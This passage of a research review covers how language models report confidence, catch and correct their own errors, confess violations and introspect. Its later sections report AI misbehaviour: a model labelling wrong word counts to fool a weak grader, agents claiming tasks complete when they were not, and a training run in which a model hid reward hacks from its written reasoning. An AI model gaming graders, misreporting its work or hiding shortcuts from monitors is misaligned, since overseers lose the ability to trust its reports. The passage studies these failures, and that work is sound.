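All of these methods have the model write its confidence as a number. The model samples each digit from a probability distribution and discards the rest of that distribution. Suppose that after "0." the next digit has a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 6. The model will write 0.9 or 0.6, although the average, 0.81, represents its confidence better than either. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out that this sampling adds noise to every report. If the model avoids the noise by always writing the same digits in the same situation, it tends to use the same few values for both right and wrong answers.

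Their alternative, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. At the end of its response the model comes to a slot for one of them. A program reads the probabilities of both and computes

$$c=\frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high})+P(\text{low})}$$

so the confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $c$ directly, by minimizing its squared distance from a target. Reinforcement learning still handles the answer and the written analysis. This sidesteps the need to stumble on low values by chance, because every attempt shows which way the confidence should move and by how much. The push still weakens when $c$ is very close to 0 or 1.

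The confidence target is the average of the attempt's outcome and the success rate across all eight attempts at the same question. As in CalibSFT, the model therefore learns to blend the attempt's chance of success with its success rate on the question. If it solves a question 40% of the time, but the content of one attempt makes success 90% likely, the ideal confidence is about 68%. This makes training more stable, but it also pulls the confidence towards the difficulty of the question.

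CREDO also uses the model's confidence to improve its answers, by giving more weight in training to attempts whose outcomes differ most from the predicted confidence, such as confident mistakes. In one run on mathematics with Qwen3-8B, CREDO's accuracy was 75%, compared with 72% without the extra weighting, 72% for answer-only training and 68% for RLCR.

The table gives AUROC from the same runs. For the models that write a number, the last column uses the average over the digit probabilities instead of that number, without further training.

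| | Written number | Read from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Answer-only | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| RLCR | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| CREDO | – | 0.93 |

Every model did better when confidence was read from the probabilities, so they contained usable information that the written numbers left out. More surprisingly, the answer-only model did at least as well as RLCR in the last column, averaging 0.86 over three runs compared with 0.85 for RLCR. On this measure, rewarding accurate confidence made the written number better reflect the information already in the probabilities, but didn't improve the model's ability to rank its answers.

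Both the direct training and the two tokens improved the results. When Fan and colleagues kept the two tokens but trained them only through the reward, AUROC fell to 0.87 and ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.26. When they kept the direct training but applied it to the digit probabilities instead, AUROC fell to 0.67.

CREDO's confidence is similar to a probe's prediction, because the difference between the two tokens' logits is also a weighted sum of the model's final activations. But CREDO's training also changes the rest of the model to make the confidence accurate. Fan and colleagues tested how much this helps by attaching a separate predictor to an answer-only model, at the same point in the response. They trained it to predict whether each answer was right, without letting it influence the model. The predictor's AUROC was 0.90 on mathematics and 0.83 on programming, compared with 0.93 and 0.87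 for CREDO.

Most of what CREDO reports was therefore available in a model that had never been trained to report its confidence. But the predictor uses activations from after the model has finished its solution, and these may reflect only flaws visible in the text, which an observer reading the same solution could also find.

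## Training models to catch errors while they reason

Because a confidence report comes with the finished answer, it can only warn the reader. Noticing confusion in the literal sense means detecting partway through a problem that something doesn't fit. The model then has to go back before it builds on the mistake. Much of the research on self-correction measures only the combined effect of detecting the problem and going back.

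### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message after a question or in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it and could continue. In Tsui's illustration, the model corrected the user at some length but stopped without comment when the same sentence was in its own reply.

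The benchmark has 2,047 errors. Some are obviously wrong answers to trivial questions, some are mistakes that another model planted in solutions to school arithmetic problems, and the rest are genuine mistakes from language models' solutions to harder mathematics. Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

$$1-\frac{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in its own reply})}{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

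and found an average of 64.5% in 14 open models without reasoning training. This is a shortfall relative to how well a model corrects the user, and the share of its own errors that it misses can be much larger. A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. So does a model that corrects 20% of the user's errors and 7% of its own, although it misses 93% of its own.

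Tsui planted errors because a model that can correct an error in a user's message evidently has the knowledge to correct the same error in its own output. But the models would never have made many of these mistakes themselves, which probably makes them easier to spot. Tsui therefore also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these, so at least that share came from not using what they knew. The rest could have come from the same failure or from a lack of knowledge, so the blind spot may account for only a small part of the mistakes that models leave uncorrected in ordinary use.

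The two versions also differ in where the error appears in the conversation, not only in whose error it is. The model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it would naturally stop after completing its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of speaker and position. Part of the blind spot may be a tendency to stop after an answer.

### What the word "Wait" does

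When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and let the models continue, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows how often four models reached the right answer after an error in their own reply, with and without the added word, and how often their reasoning versions did.

| | No addition | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
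|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and Tsui attributes this to their training data. In five datasets commonly used to fine-tune ordinary models, the typical example contains none of the words that signal a correction, such as "wait", "hold on" or "hmm". People write demonstrations without visible mistakes, and they prefer answers of this kind when rating them. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the median example contains 30 of these words in one collection and 170 in the other. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such traces, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it must have learned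 a general habit of checking its earlier work.

This explains much of why reasoning models recover from mistakes, but the benchmark can't show whether the models notice their mistakes. Every item contains an error, so a model that wrote "wait" after every sentence would do as well as one that wrote it only after mistakes. And when Tsui adds the word, the model doesn't have to notice that something is wrong. The experiment shows that models can often find an error once something makes them look for it.

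### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

Reasoning models look back over their reasoning without prompting. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they abandon unhelpful thoughts inserted into that reasoning. It uses four kinds: uninformative rambling, thoughts about an unrelated question, thoughts that answer a slightly different question, and thoughts that lead to a wrong answer.

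Yang and colleagues first tested whether models could recognise unhelpful thoughts outside their own reasoning. They showed a model a question and a thought, and asked, for example, whether the thought solved this question or a different one. The models recognised most of the unhelpful thoughts. But when the researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' own reasoning, performance dropped sharply. Models tended to continue an irrelevant thought as if it were their own. Larger models had more trouble than smaller ones recovering from short irrelevant thoughts, even when instructed to re-examine their reasoning. The smallest models were also the least distracted when an irrelevant inserted thought invited a harmful response.

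These results seem to conflict with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot. One explanation is that an irrelevant thought need not contain a false statement. Each step can be correct while the whole answers a different question, and the model can't detect that by checking the steps individually. The recognition test also gives the model a large hint, because asking whether a thought is relevant suggests that it might not be. In ordinary reasoning, the model has to consider that possibility without being prompted.

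Training for reasoning can make models less ready to admit ignorance. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on reasoning traces and reinforcement learning both improved the calibration of stated confidence on reasoning-heavy tasks, but that reasoning models said "I don't know" significantly less often on factual questions. They interpret this as a weaker awareness of the limits of their knowledge, at least in small models. The models could equally have become less willing to say it, since rewards based only on the final answer discourage "I don't know" even in a model that can still tell when it is guessing. In their survey of metacognition, Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring better self-monitoring.

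### Teaching a model to reason with self-correction

If outcome rewards don't reliably produce self-monitoring, researchers can try showing models examples of it. *Mirroring the Mind* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from cases where a model derives the right answer and then discards it. In one example, the researchers gave a small Qwen3 model the relevant documents and asked it who the child of Caroline LeRoy's spouse was. The model worked out that she had married Daniel Webster and found his son, Fletcher Webster. It then recognized that Fletcher came from an earlier marriage, assumed without justification that the child had to be Caroline's too, and answered that the documents didn't contain the answer. On three sets of such multi-step questions, at least a third of a larger Qwen3 model's wrong answers followed this pattern.

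Here the model's reasoning contained too much doubt, or doubt in the wrong place. Kim and colleagues propose a three-step remedy, Metacognitive Behavioral Tuning (MBT).

1. A much larger teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, receives questions from the HotpotQA training set together with the documents and the correct answers. It writes reasoning traces with five phases: understanding the question, planning, working through the steps while questioning each one, correcting mistakes, and verifying the conclusion.
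2. The smaller model learns to imitate these traces.
3. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for final answers that overlap with the correct ones.

In one version, the teacher writes each trace from scratch. In the other, it rewrites a trace that the smaller model wrote. If that trace contains a mistake, the teacher keeps the mistake, adds a passage in which the reasoner discovers it, and steers the reasoning to the right answer.

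The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions that it had not trained on. Runaway traces exceeded the limit of 32,768 tokens, usually because the model was repeating itself. The last row shows a comparison model that first learned to imitate the teacher's ordinary traces, without the five phases, and then went through the same reinforcement learning.

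| | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Runaway traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.7% | 1,403 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.3% | 2,447 | 73 |
| MBT, traces from scratch | 63.4% | 485 | 0 |
| MBT, rewritten traces | 63.6% | 739 | 1 |
| Teacher's ordinary traces | 66.6% | 5,450 | 285 |

MBT clearly makes reasoning shorter and more stable. Compared with plain reinforcement learning, it improves accuracy by only about two percentage points in this model, but by about ten in the smallest one. The teacher's ordinary traces improve accuracy more than MBT does. On a third set of questions, the 4-billion-parameter model was no more accurate with MBT than with reinforcement learning alone.

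None of this measures error detection. Kim and colleagues report a "metacognition score", on which the model trained with rewritten traces came first. But another language model assigns this score by rating from 0 to 5 how actively a trace displays behaviours such as planning and self-correction, regardless of whether the answer is right. A trace full of pointless checks could therefore score highly. A more direct test would be to plant errors in some traces but not others, and count how often the model flags an error in each group. The researchers' analysis of discarded answers would also work well as a before-and-after measure.

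### Phrases of doubt without detection

Training of this kind can teach a model to write "wait, that doesn't follow" with little connection to whether anything is wrong. This is one case of a broader worry that models imitate the expressions of doubt in the text they are trained on. For each word in a training trace, the model's penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to that word. Suppose that in 20% of the traces the first conclusion is wrong and the next word is "wait", while in the other 80% the conclusion is right and the trace continues. A model that gives "wait" a probability of 1% every time has an average penalty of 0.93 for that word. If it learns only how common "wait" is, and gives it 20% every time, the penalty falls to 0.50. The penalty reaches zero only if the model distinguishes wrong conclusions from right ones.

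Imitation does reward detection, but nearly half of the possible improvement comes from learning the frequency of the phrase, which is far easier. In MBT, the smaller model may be unable to achieve some of the rest, because the teacher is given the correct answer and can place its doubts accordingly. When the teacher's doubt depends on that answer, the smaller model, which doesn't have it, can at best reproduce how often teachers express doubt in similar passages.

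Reinforcement learning on top of this may not fix the problem, because checking every draft can raise accuracy. Suppose a model's first drafts are right 60% of the time. If rechecking them all repairs a quarter of the wrong drafts and spoils 5% of the right ones, accuracy rises to 67%. A reward for right answers would therefore reinforce rechecking every draft, even though the decision to recheck doesn't indicate which drafts are wrong.

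Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-R1*, in effect assume that the phrases do carry some information. They use a second model to supervise the reasoning model, which they don't train further. A program counts words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in each stretch of reasoning, and when they become unusually frequent, the second model looks for errors and inserts advice. The stronger version of the system raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems from 84% to 87% and shortened its output by about 30%. The gain doesn't show that the words mark real errors, because the second model also plans the approach, runs checks at regular intervals regardless of the wording, and cuts the reasoning off at a limit.

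### Learning to tell a good action from a mistake

Another approach rewards the model's judgement without dictating the wording of its reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps, for example by navigating a shopping website. Agents usually learn from records of expert behaviour, which show what to do but not which plausible alternatives to reject.

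Agentic Critical Training (ACT) takes each step in the expert's record and samples an action from the untrained model in the same situation. If the two actions differ, the model sees both in random order, reasons about them and picks one. Picking the expert's action earns 1 point. An answer in the wrong format loses half a point, and in most environments a permitted action other than the expert's earns 0.1. The model gets no points for particular words, so a stock phrase of doubt helps its score only if it leads to better choices. After this stage, the model is trained to imitate the expert in the usual way and then goes through ordinary reinforcement learning. When it finally acts, it isn't given pairs to choose from.

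The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. The first two columns are success rates, and the third is an average score out of 100. For the second row, the researchers replaced ACT with the same amount of additional reinforcement learning.

| | Household | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 39.5% | 30.5 |
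| The same with extra reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 33.4% | 20.1 |
| ACT, then both | 96.2% | 42.8% | 34.6 |

These results again measure task success, but Liu and colleagues also tested the model's judgement directly on 400 new pairs of household actions. After the ACT stage, the model chose the expert's action in 86.5% of pairs, and in 80.8% when it had to choose without reasoning first. The researchers then inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the other action into the model's reasoning. The original model followed the argument 82% of the time and chose correctly in only 2% of pairs, while the trained model followed it 28% of the time and chose correctly in 51%. Yang and colleagues had found that reasoning models are bad at resisting this kind of inserted thought, so the improvement is encouraging and among the better evidence that training can help a model reject faulty reasoning.

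Choosing between two actions is still easier than noticing that a single action is wrong, because one of the two is guaranteed to be a mistake. The model also doesn't need to learn anything about itself, since an observer could learn to recognise good actions from the same pairs. The mistakes don't have to be the model's own either, because pairs from the 8-billion-parameter model worked for training a 4-billion-parameter one.

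*Agent-Reflex* (2026) comes closer to a situation where an agent must notice that something doesn't fit. It disturbs the feedback an agent receives from its tools, compares attempts that recovered with attempts that failed, and turns the differences into training material. The trained agents coped better with unreliable tools and users on six groups of benchmarks, which could reflect better detection or simply more double-checking.

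### Admitting errors afterwards

A model can also report its mistakes after it has finished. Whether it reports a mistake then depends on both recognising it and being willing to admit it. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, recognises 60 of them and admits 30. Training it to be more candid can raise the number it admits to 60, but no higher unless it also learns to recognise more of its mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a typical case, in which agents reported tasks as complete while the state of the system showed otherwise. The book treats this as a failure of self-monitoring because the agents never checked their claims against the state of the system, though such a report could also be a lie.

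Self-report fine-tuning almost exclusively trains a model's willingness to admit errors. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used 385 school-level questions, each paired once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A follow-up message asks whether the answer was true, and the example response is honest. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, including the wrong answers, so it learned both to make occasional mistakes and to admit them. The questions were easy, and GPT-4.1 had generated them and their answers itself, so the errors can't have been hard for it to recognise.

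The admissions generalized surprisingly far. Li and colleagues gave the model long tasks with an instruction it was told to keep secret, such as to book only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more. They then asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the replies with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, and has a maximum of 1. The original model always denied having a hidden objective, for an F1 of 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. But the secret instruction was in the text the model had received, so the model only had to be willing to repeat it. The test did not require it to discover an error it had overlooked, and its success in carrying out the instruction did not affect the score.

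OpenAI's work on confessions comes closer to testing both abilities. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report, called a confession, after its answer (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. Another model scores the report only for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can earn reward for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

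In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaves. If it broke instructions in a fifth of the cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

When the model failed to confess a violation, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or because it didn't realise it had made a mistake. The violations it did confess were often ones it had every opportunity to know about. In one task, it had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It noted in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to guarantee, but labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" anyway, which fooled a weak grader. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong. During training, the weak grader caught fewer and fewer of these violations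 in the answers, while the model eventually confessed to nearly all of them.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is to be expected, because admitting a known cheat is easier than inventing a convincing cover story. The argument doesn't extend to honest mistakes, because a model can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed. Their follow-up analysis found that when the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. This change could reflect better detection, greater candour or more thorough reporting. In tests for deliberate underperformance, the trained model seemed to do worse, mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it did so to avoid a threatened consequence.

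Barak and colleagues also suggest that a model may have an advantage when it confesses to its own behaviour, because it can use the activations from its original answer as well as the text. They propose testing whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own transcripts than about another model's, but leave this for later work. Until someone makes that comparison, a good confession could simply result from reading the transcript carefully.

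### When training acts on the written reasoning

OpenAI kept the reward for confessions separate from the reward for answers. When training penalizes the reasoning itself, a model may mention its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes this result in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. The run penalized reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, and the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the shortcuts did not decline. Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose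 from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the training by the text alone would have seen a large improvement.

A reward for writing "I may have made a mistake here" could make the phrase more common without improving error detection, just as the penalty made talk of shortcuts rarer without reducing shortcuts. It would also make the traces less useful as evidence, because a phrase that training has directly encouraged or suppressed is a poor sign of what the model has noticed. ACT avoids this by rewarding the model's choice regardless of wording. MBT's reinforcement learning reward doesn't depend on wording either, but its imitation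 stage has already shaped the wording.

### Knowing and acting

Even a model that detects its errors may not do anything about them. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models how confident they were before they could work on each problem, and again after they had answered. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy in both cases, but the models did not consistently reason longer on the problems they were less sure about.

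*MIRROR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about 16 models. The models were overconfident, but their self-assessments roughly reflected which subjects they were better and worse at. They still failed to use this information when choosing how to act. The paper identifies control, rather than monitoring, as the bottleneck.

Cao and colleagues therefore built a harness, an external program that acts on the confidence reports for the model. They first had the model solve 100 practice problems and trained a small classifier to predict from the two confidence values whether an answer was right. On new problems, the program accepts an answer if the classifier predicts that it is right, and otherwise has the model try again. For each new attempt, the program gives the model its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake.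 If there are several attempts, the model compares them and picks one.

With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy on 1,859 difficult questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, using an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Making four attempts at every question and having a model combine them reached 53.7% at almost twice the cost. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the problems where the model was initially least confident, but fell from 67% to 64% on those where it was most confident.

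These gains may come from the extra attempts rather than from acting on doubt, since extra attempts help with hard problems however they are chosen. The best check is a smaller experiment on 100 questions, in which the researchers assigned retries at random but kept the average number of attempts the same. Accuracy was 45.7% with random retries, 47.0% with the full harness and 44.0% with a single attempt. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for the harness runs from 37% to 57%, so the experiment can't show that the model's doubts were a better guide than chance.

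The harness also hides the confidence values when the model picks among its attempts, because they were of little use there. The model's stated confidence after answering had a standard deviation of 0.27 across problems, but the median standard deviation across attempts at the same problem was 0.048. Choosing the attempt with the highest confidence gave 44.0% on the 100 questions, no better than a single attempt. The small variation within a problem is partly unavoidable, since attempts that all succeed or all fail ought to get similar confidence. But it would also be expected if the model mostly recognises hard problems and seldom detects that a particular attempt has gone wrong.

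## Comparing a model's self-knowledge with an outside observer's

A model that mostly recognises hard problems has no advantage over an observer who can recognise them too. This suggests a way to test for self-knowledge without examining the model's internals. Researchers train a second model, the observer, on records of the first model's behaviour, and have both predict what the first model will do on new questions. If the first model has private information about itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than the observer. If the two do equally well, the first model's self-reports may still be useful, but an observer could have provided the same information.

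### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced this form of the test. It defines a model as knowing a fact about itself by introspection if the model reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same training data and the same question, does not. For example, a model might report that it is bad at three-digit multiplication. If the training data contained many corrections of the model's multiplication, a stronger model could draw the same conclusion from them, so the report is probably not introspective. The report could be introspective if the data contained no such corrections.

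Binder and colleagues asked models hypothetical questions about themselves. One question asked what the second character of the model's response would be if it had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Others asked whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. Asking for a property of the response kept the model from simply writing the response, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of tasks, trained an observer on the same examples, and tested both on six other sets.

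| Model to predict | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. General ability can't explain this self-prediction advantage, because each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. More examples wouldn't have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. The advantage was smaller for the older GPT-3.5, at less than one percentage point.

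The self-trained models also learned how likely their behaviour was, although their training examples showed only the most likely behaviour. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Asked for the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training on its own behaviour cut the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training to predict another model cut the gap only to 21.3.

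In a follow-up experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also shifted its answers to other questions, but the new training included no questions about its own behaviour. On questions where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model relying on memorised facts about itself would not have followed the change, but this model's predictions did, though far from perfectly.

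Binder and colleagues suspect that the models use self-simulation, working out internally what they would write and then identifying the relevant property of that response. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that this would still count as privileged access, because the prompt alone doesn't reveal the simulated response.

Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. All of these depend on long outputs, which a model can hardly simulate before producing its first word. The advantage also disappeared in predicting whether Llama would give in to a hint or to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", where Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Training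 on self-prediction brought no consistent gains on other tests of self-knowledge either. These failures matter more than the successes with single words for a reasoning model, which may write thousands of words before its answer.

### How good the observer has to be

The result of the test depends on the choice of observer. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues for a demanding one. It responds to Comşa and Shanahan, who had counted it as introspection when a model looked at a sentence it had just written and correctly reported its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Song and colleagues compare this to a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else has used on them, and says they have a fever. The report is correct and has the right cause, but anyone in the room could have made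 it. They therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

In a test of the temperature reports, four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a "factual", "crazy" or ordinary sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always judged it high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models were no better at judging the temperature used for their own sentences than for other models' sentences.

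Neither the models nor the observers did better than chance in the second experiment, so the tie shows that these models couldn't report their temperature, not that an observer had matched a real ability. Temperature is also hard for a model to report because the software applies it after the network has computed its word probabilities. A model could in principle still detect a high temperature from words in its text to which it had given a low probability, but nobody had trained these models to do that.

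The requirement about computation is useful for judging confidence reports. In the fine-tuning experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, one stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as ten sampled answers did. The report meets the requirement when compared with sampling, because a third party would need about ten times as much computation to get the same information that way. But a classifier trained on the model's past results also takes little computation to run. Song and colleagues limit the comparison to third parties "without special knowledge of the situation", which leaves it unclear whether such a classifier counts. It should count for someone deciding whether the reports add anything, because anyone with an answer key can build one.

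An observer can also be too different from the model it predicts for a fair comparison. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection to Binder and colleagues' experiment in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Two models with different training will generalise differently from the same examples, so an observer might do badly just because it is a different kind of model. None of Binder and colleagues' observers was nearly identical to the model it predicted.

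To control for this, Song, Mahowald and Hu compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The probability a model gives each sentence shows which one it is more likely to produce. They also asked the model directly which sentence was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

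A model's stated preferences had a correlation of at most 0.25 with its own probabilities, and matched those of a nearly identical model about as well. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. The results were the same when models judged which of two words better continued a text, even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make the models agree.

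These models had no training in reporting their own preferences, and Binder and colleagues had found that untrained models do badly, so the two results are compatible. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) supports the objection about similarity. It reports that models trained to explain their own internal processes do it better than other models trained to explain them, even more capable ones, and that an explainer does better the more it resembles its target. This type of self-knowledge therefore seems to be a matter of degree, with very similar models sharing much of it. That would make it less private than the word "introspection" suggests, though a model's confidence report could still contain information that an unrelated observer lacks.

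### Predicting whether an answer is right

A model could simulate its answer perfectly and still not know whether the answer is right, a distinction Binder and colleagues also make. In their experiments, the model had to predict only a simple property of its own output, whereas correctness also depends on facts the model can't access directly. According to their review, Kadavath and colleagues compared self-prediction in 2022 with prediction by another model, and found mixed but generally positive evidence that models of the GPT-3 generation were better at predicting their own knowledge.

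Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on larger models in *Generalized Correctness Models* and reached the opposite conclusion. They collected answers by Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and trained both models to predict which answers were right. The predictor saw the question and the answer in one version, and only the question in the other. The table gives AUROC.

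| | Answer shown: Qwen predicts | Answer shown: Llama predicts | Answer hidden: Qwen predicts | Answer hidden: Llama predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's correctness | 0.838 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's correctness | 0.875 | 0.788 | 0.753 | 0.747 |

With the answers shown, Qwen was far better than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of the questions right and Llama got 78.3%. A predictor that can see an answer can partly rely on its own knowledge of the subject to judge it, and Qwen's advantage in knowledge outweighed any private information Llama had about its own answers.

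Hiding the answers removes most of that benefit, so a private signal would be easier to detect. Qwen still predicted Llama slightly better than Llama predicted itself. Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy, which was 78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama. These figures are almost uninformative, because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, and always predicting "right" would score about the same.

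The AUROC figures are more informative, and they are consistent with a small private signal. If Qwen were only a better predictor in general, it should lead Llama by a similar margin on both targets. It leads by 0.031 when predicting itself but by only 0.006 when predicting Llama. Averaging over both targets removes the difference in general ability, and self-prediction then scores about 0.012 higher than predicting the other model. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives 0.009 and 0.005. Each of these differences is small enough to be chance, but all three favor self-prediction.

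Xiao and colleagues then trained the small Qwen3-8B as a general observer on the graded answers of eight models, with each model's name in the prompt. They compared it with eight specialised versions, each trained on a single model's answers. On MMLU, the general version had an average AUROC of 0.866, against 0.825 for the specialised ones. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's own answers (0.867 against 0.835). Including the model's name made little difference in a variant that saw only the chosen option, where leaving it out lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

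They conclude that estimating confidence is a skill that works across models and doesn't rely on introspection. The results support the first claim well. But the general observer had seen eight times as many graded answers as each specialised one, so its success shows that a large record is more useful than any private signal, but doesn't rule out such a signal.

### Questions on which models disagree

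Models agree so often that private self-knowledge would be hard to see in these results. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. An observer that knew only which questions it would get right itself, and assumed the other model was the same, would predict the other model correctly 80 times. Such knowledge could improve predictions only on the remaining 20 questions, and raising accuracy there by 10 percentage points would change the total by two questions.

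Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, therefore looked at those cases separately. They used three models of similar size: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own activations on the question, and others used a different model's activations on the same question. All the probes learned from the same record of right and wrong answers, so they differed only in which model's activations they used.

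On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no general advantage. Gemma was an exception on factual questions, but its activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so its advantage seems to come from representing questions well rather than from self-knowledge. The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so the outside probes could do well by detecting questions that were hard for both models.

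Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. On three sets of factual questions, the model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and question set. They gave no advantage on the two sets of mathematics problems, and the outside probes were mostly better on one of these.

The advantage on facts is about 5%, but this is not a difference in accuracy or AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closes:

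$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

When a fourth, larger model was added as an observer, the three original models' advantages on facts ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The largest was Gemma's on TriviaQA, where 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap between the outside probe and a perfect score. This implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. By the same calculation, the models' own probes scored between roughly 0.50 and 0.57 in all nine cases. So on the questions that separate the models, even a model's own activations predicted its success only slightly better than chance. These figures are averages over all layers, including early ones that carry no private signal. At the best layers, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.08.

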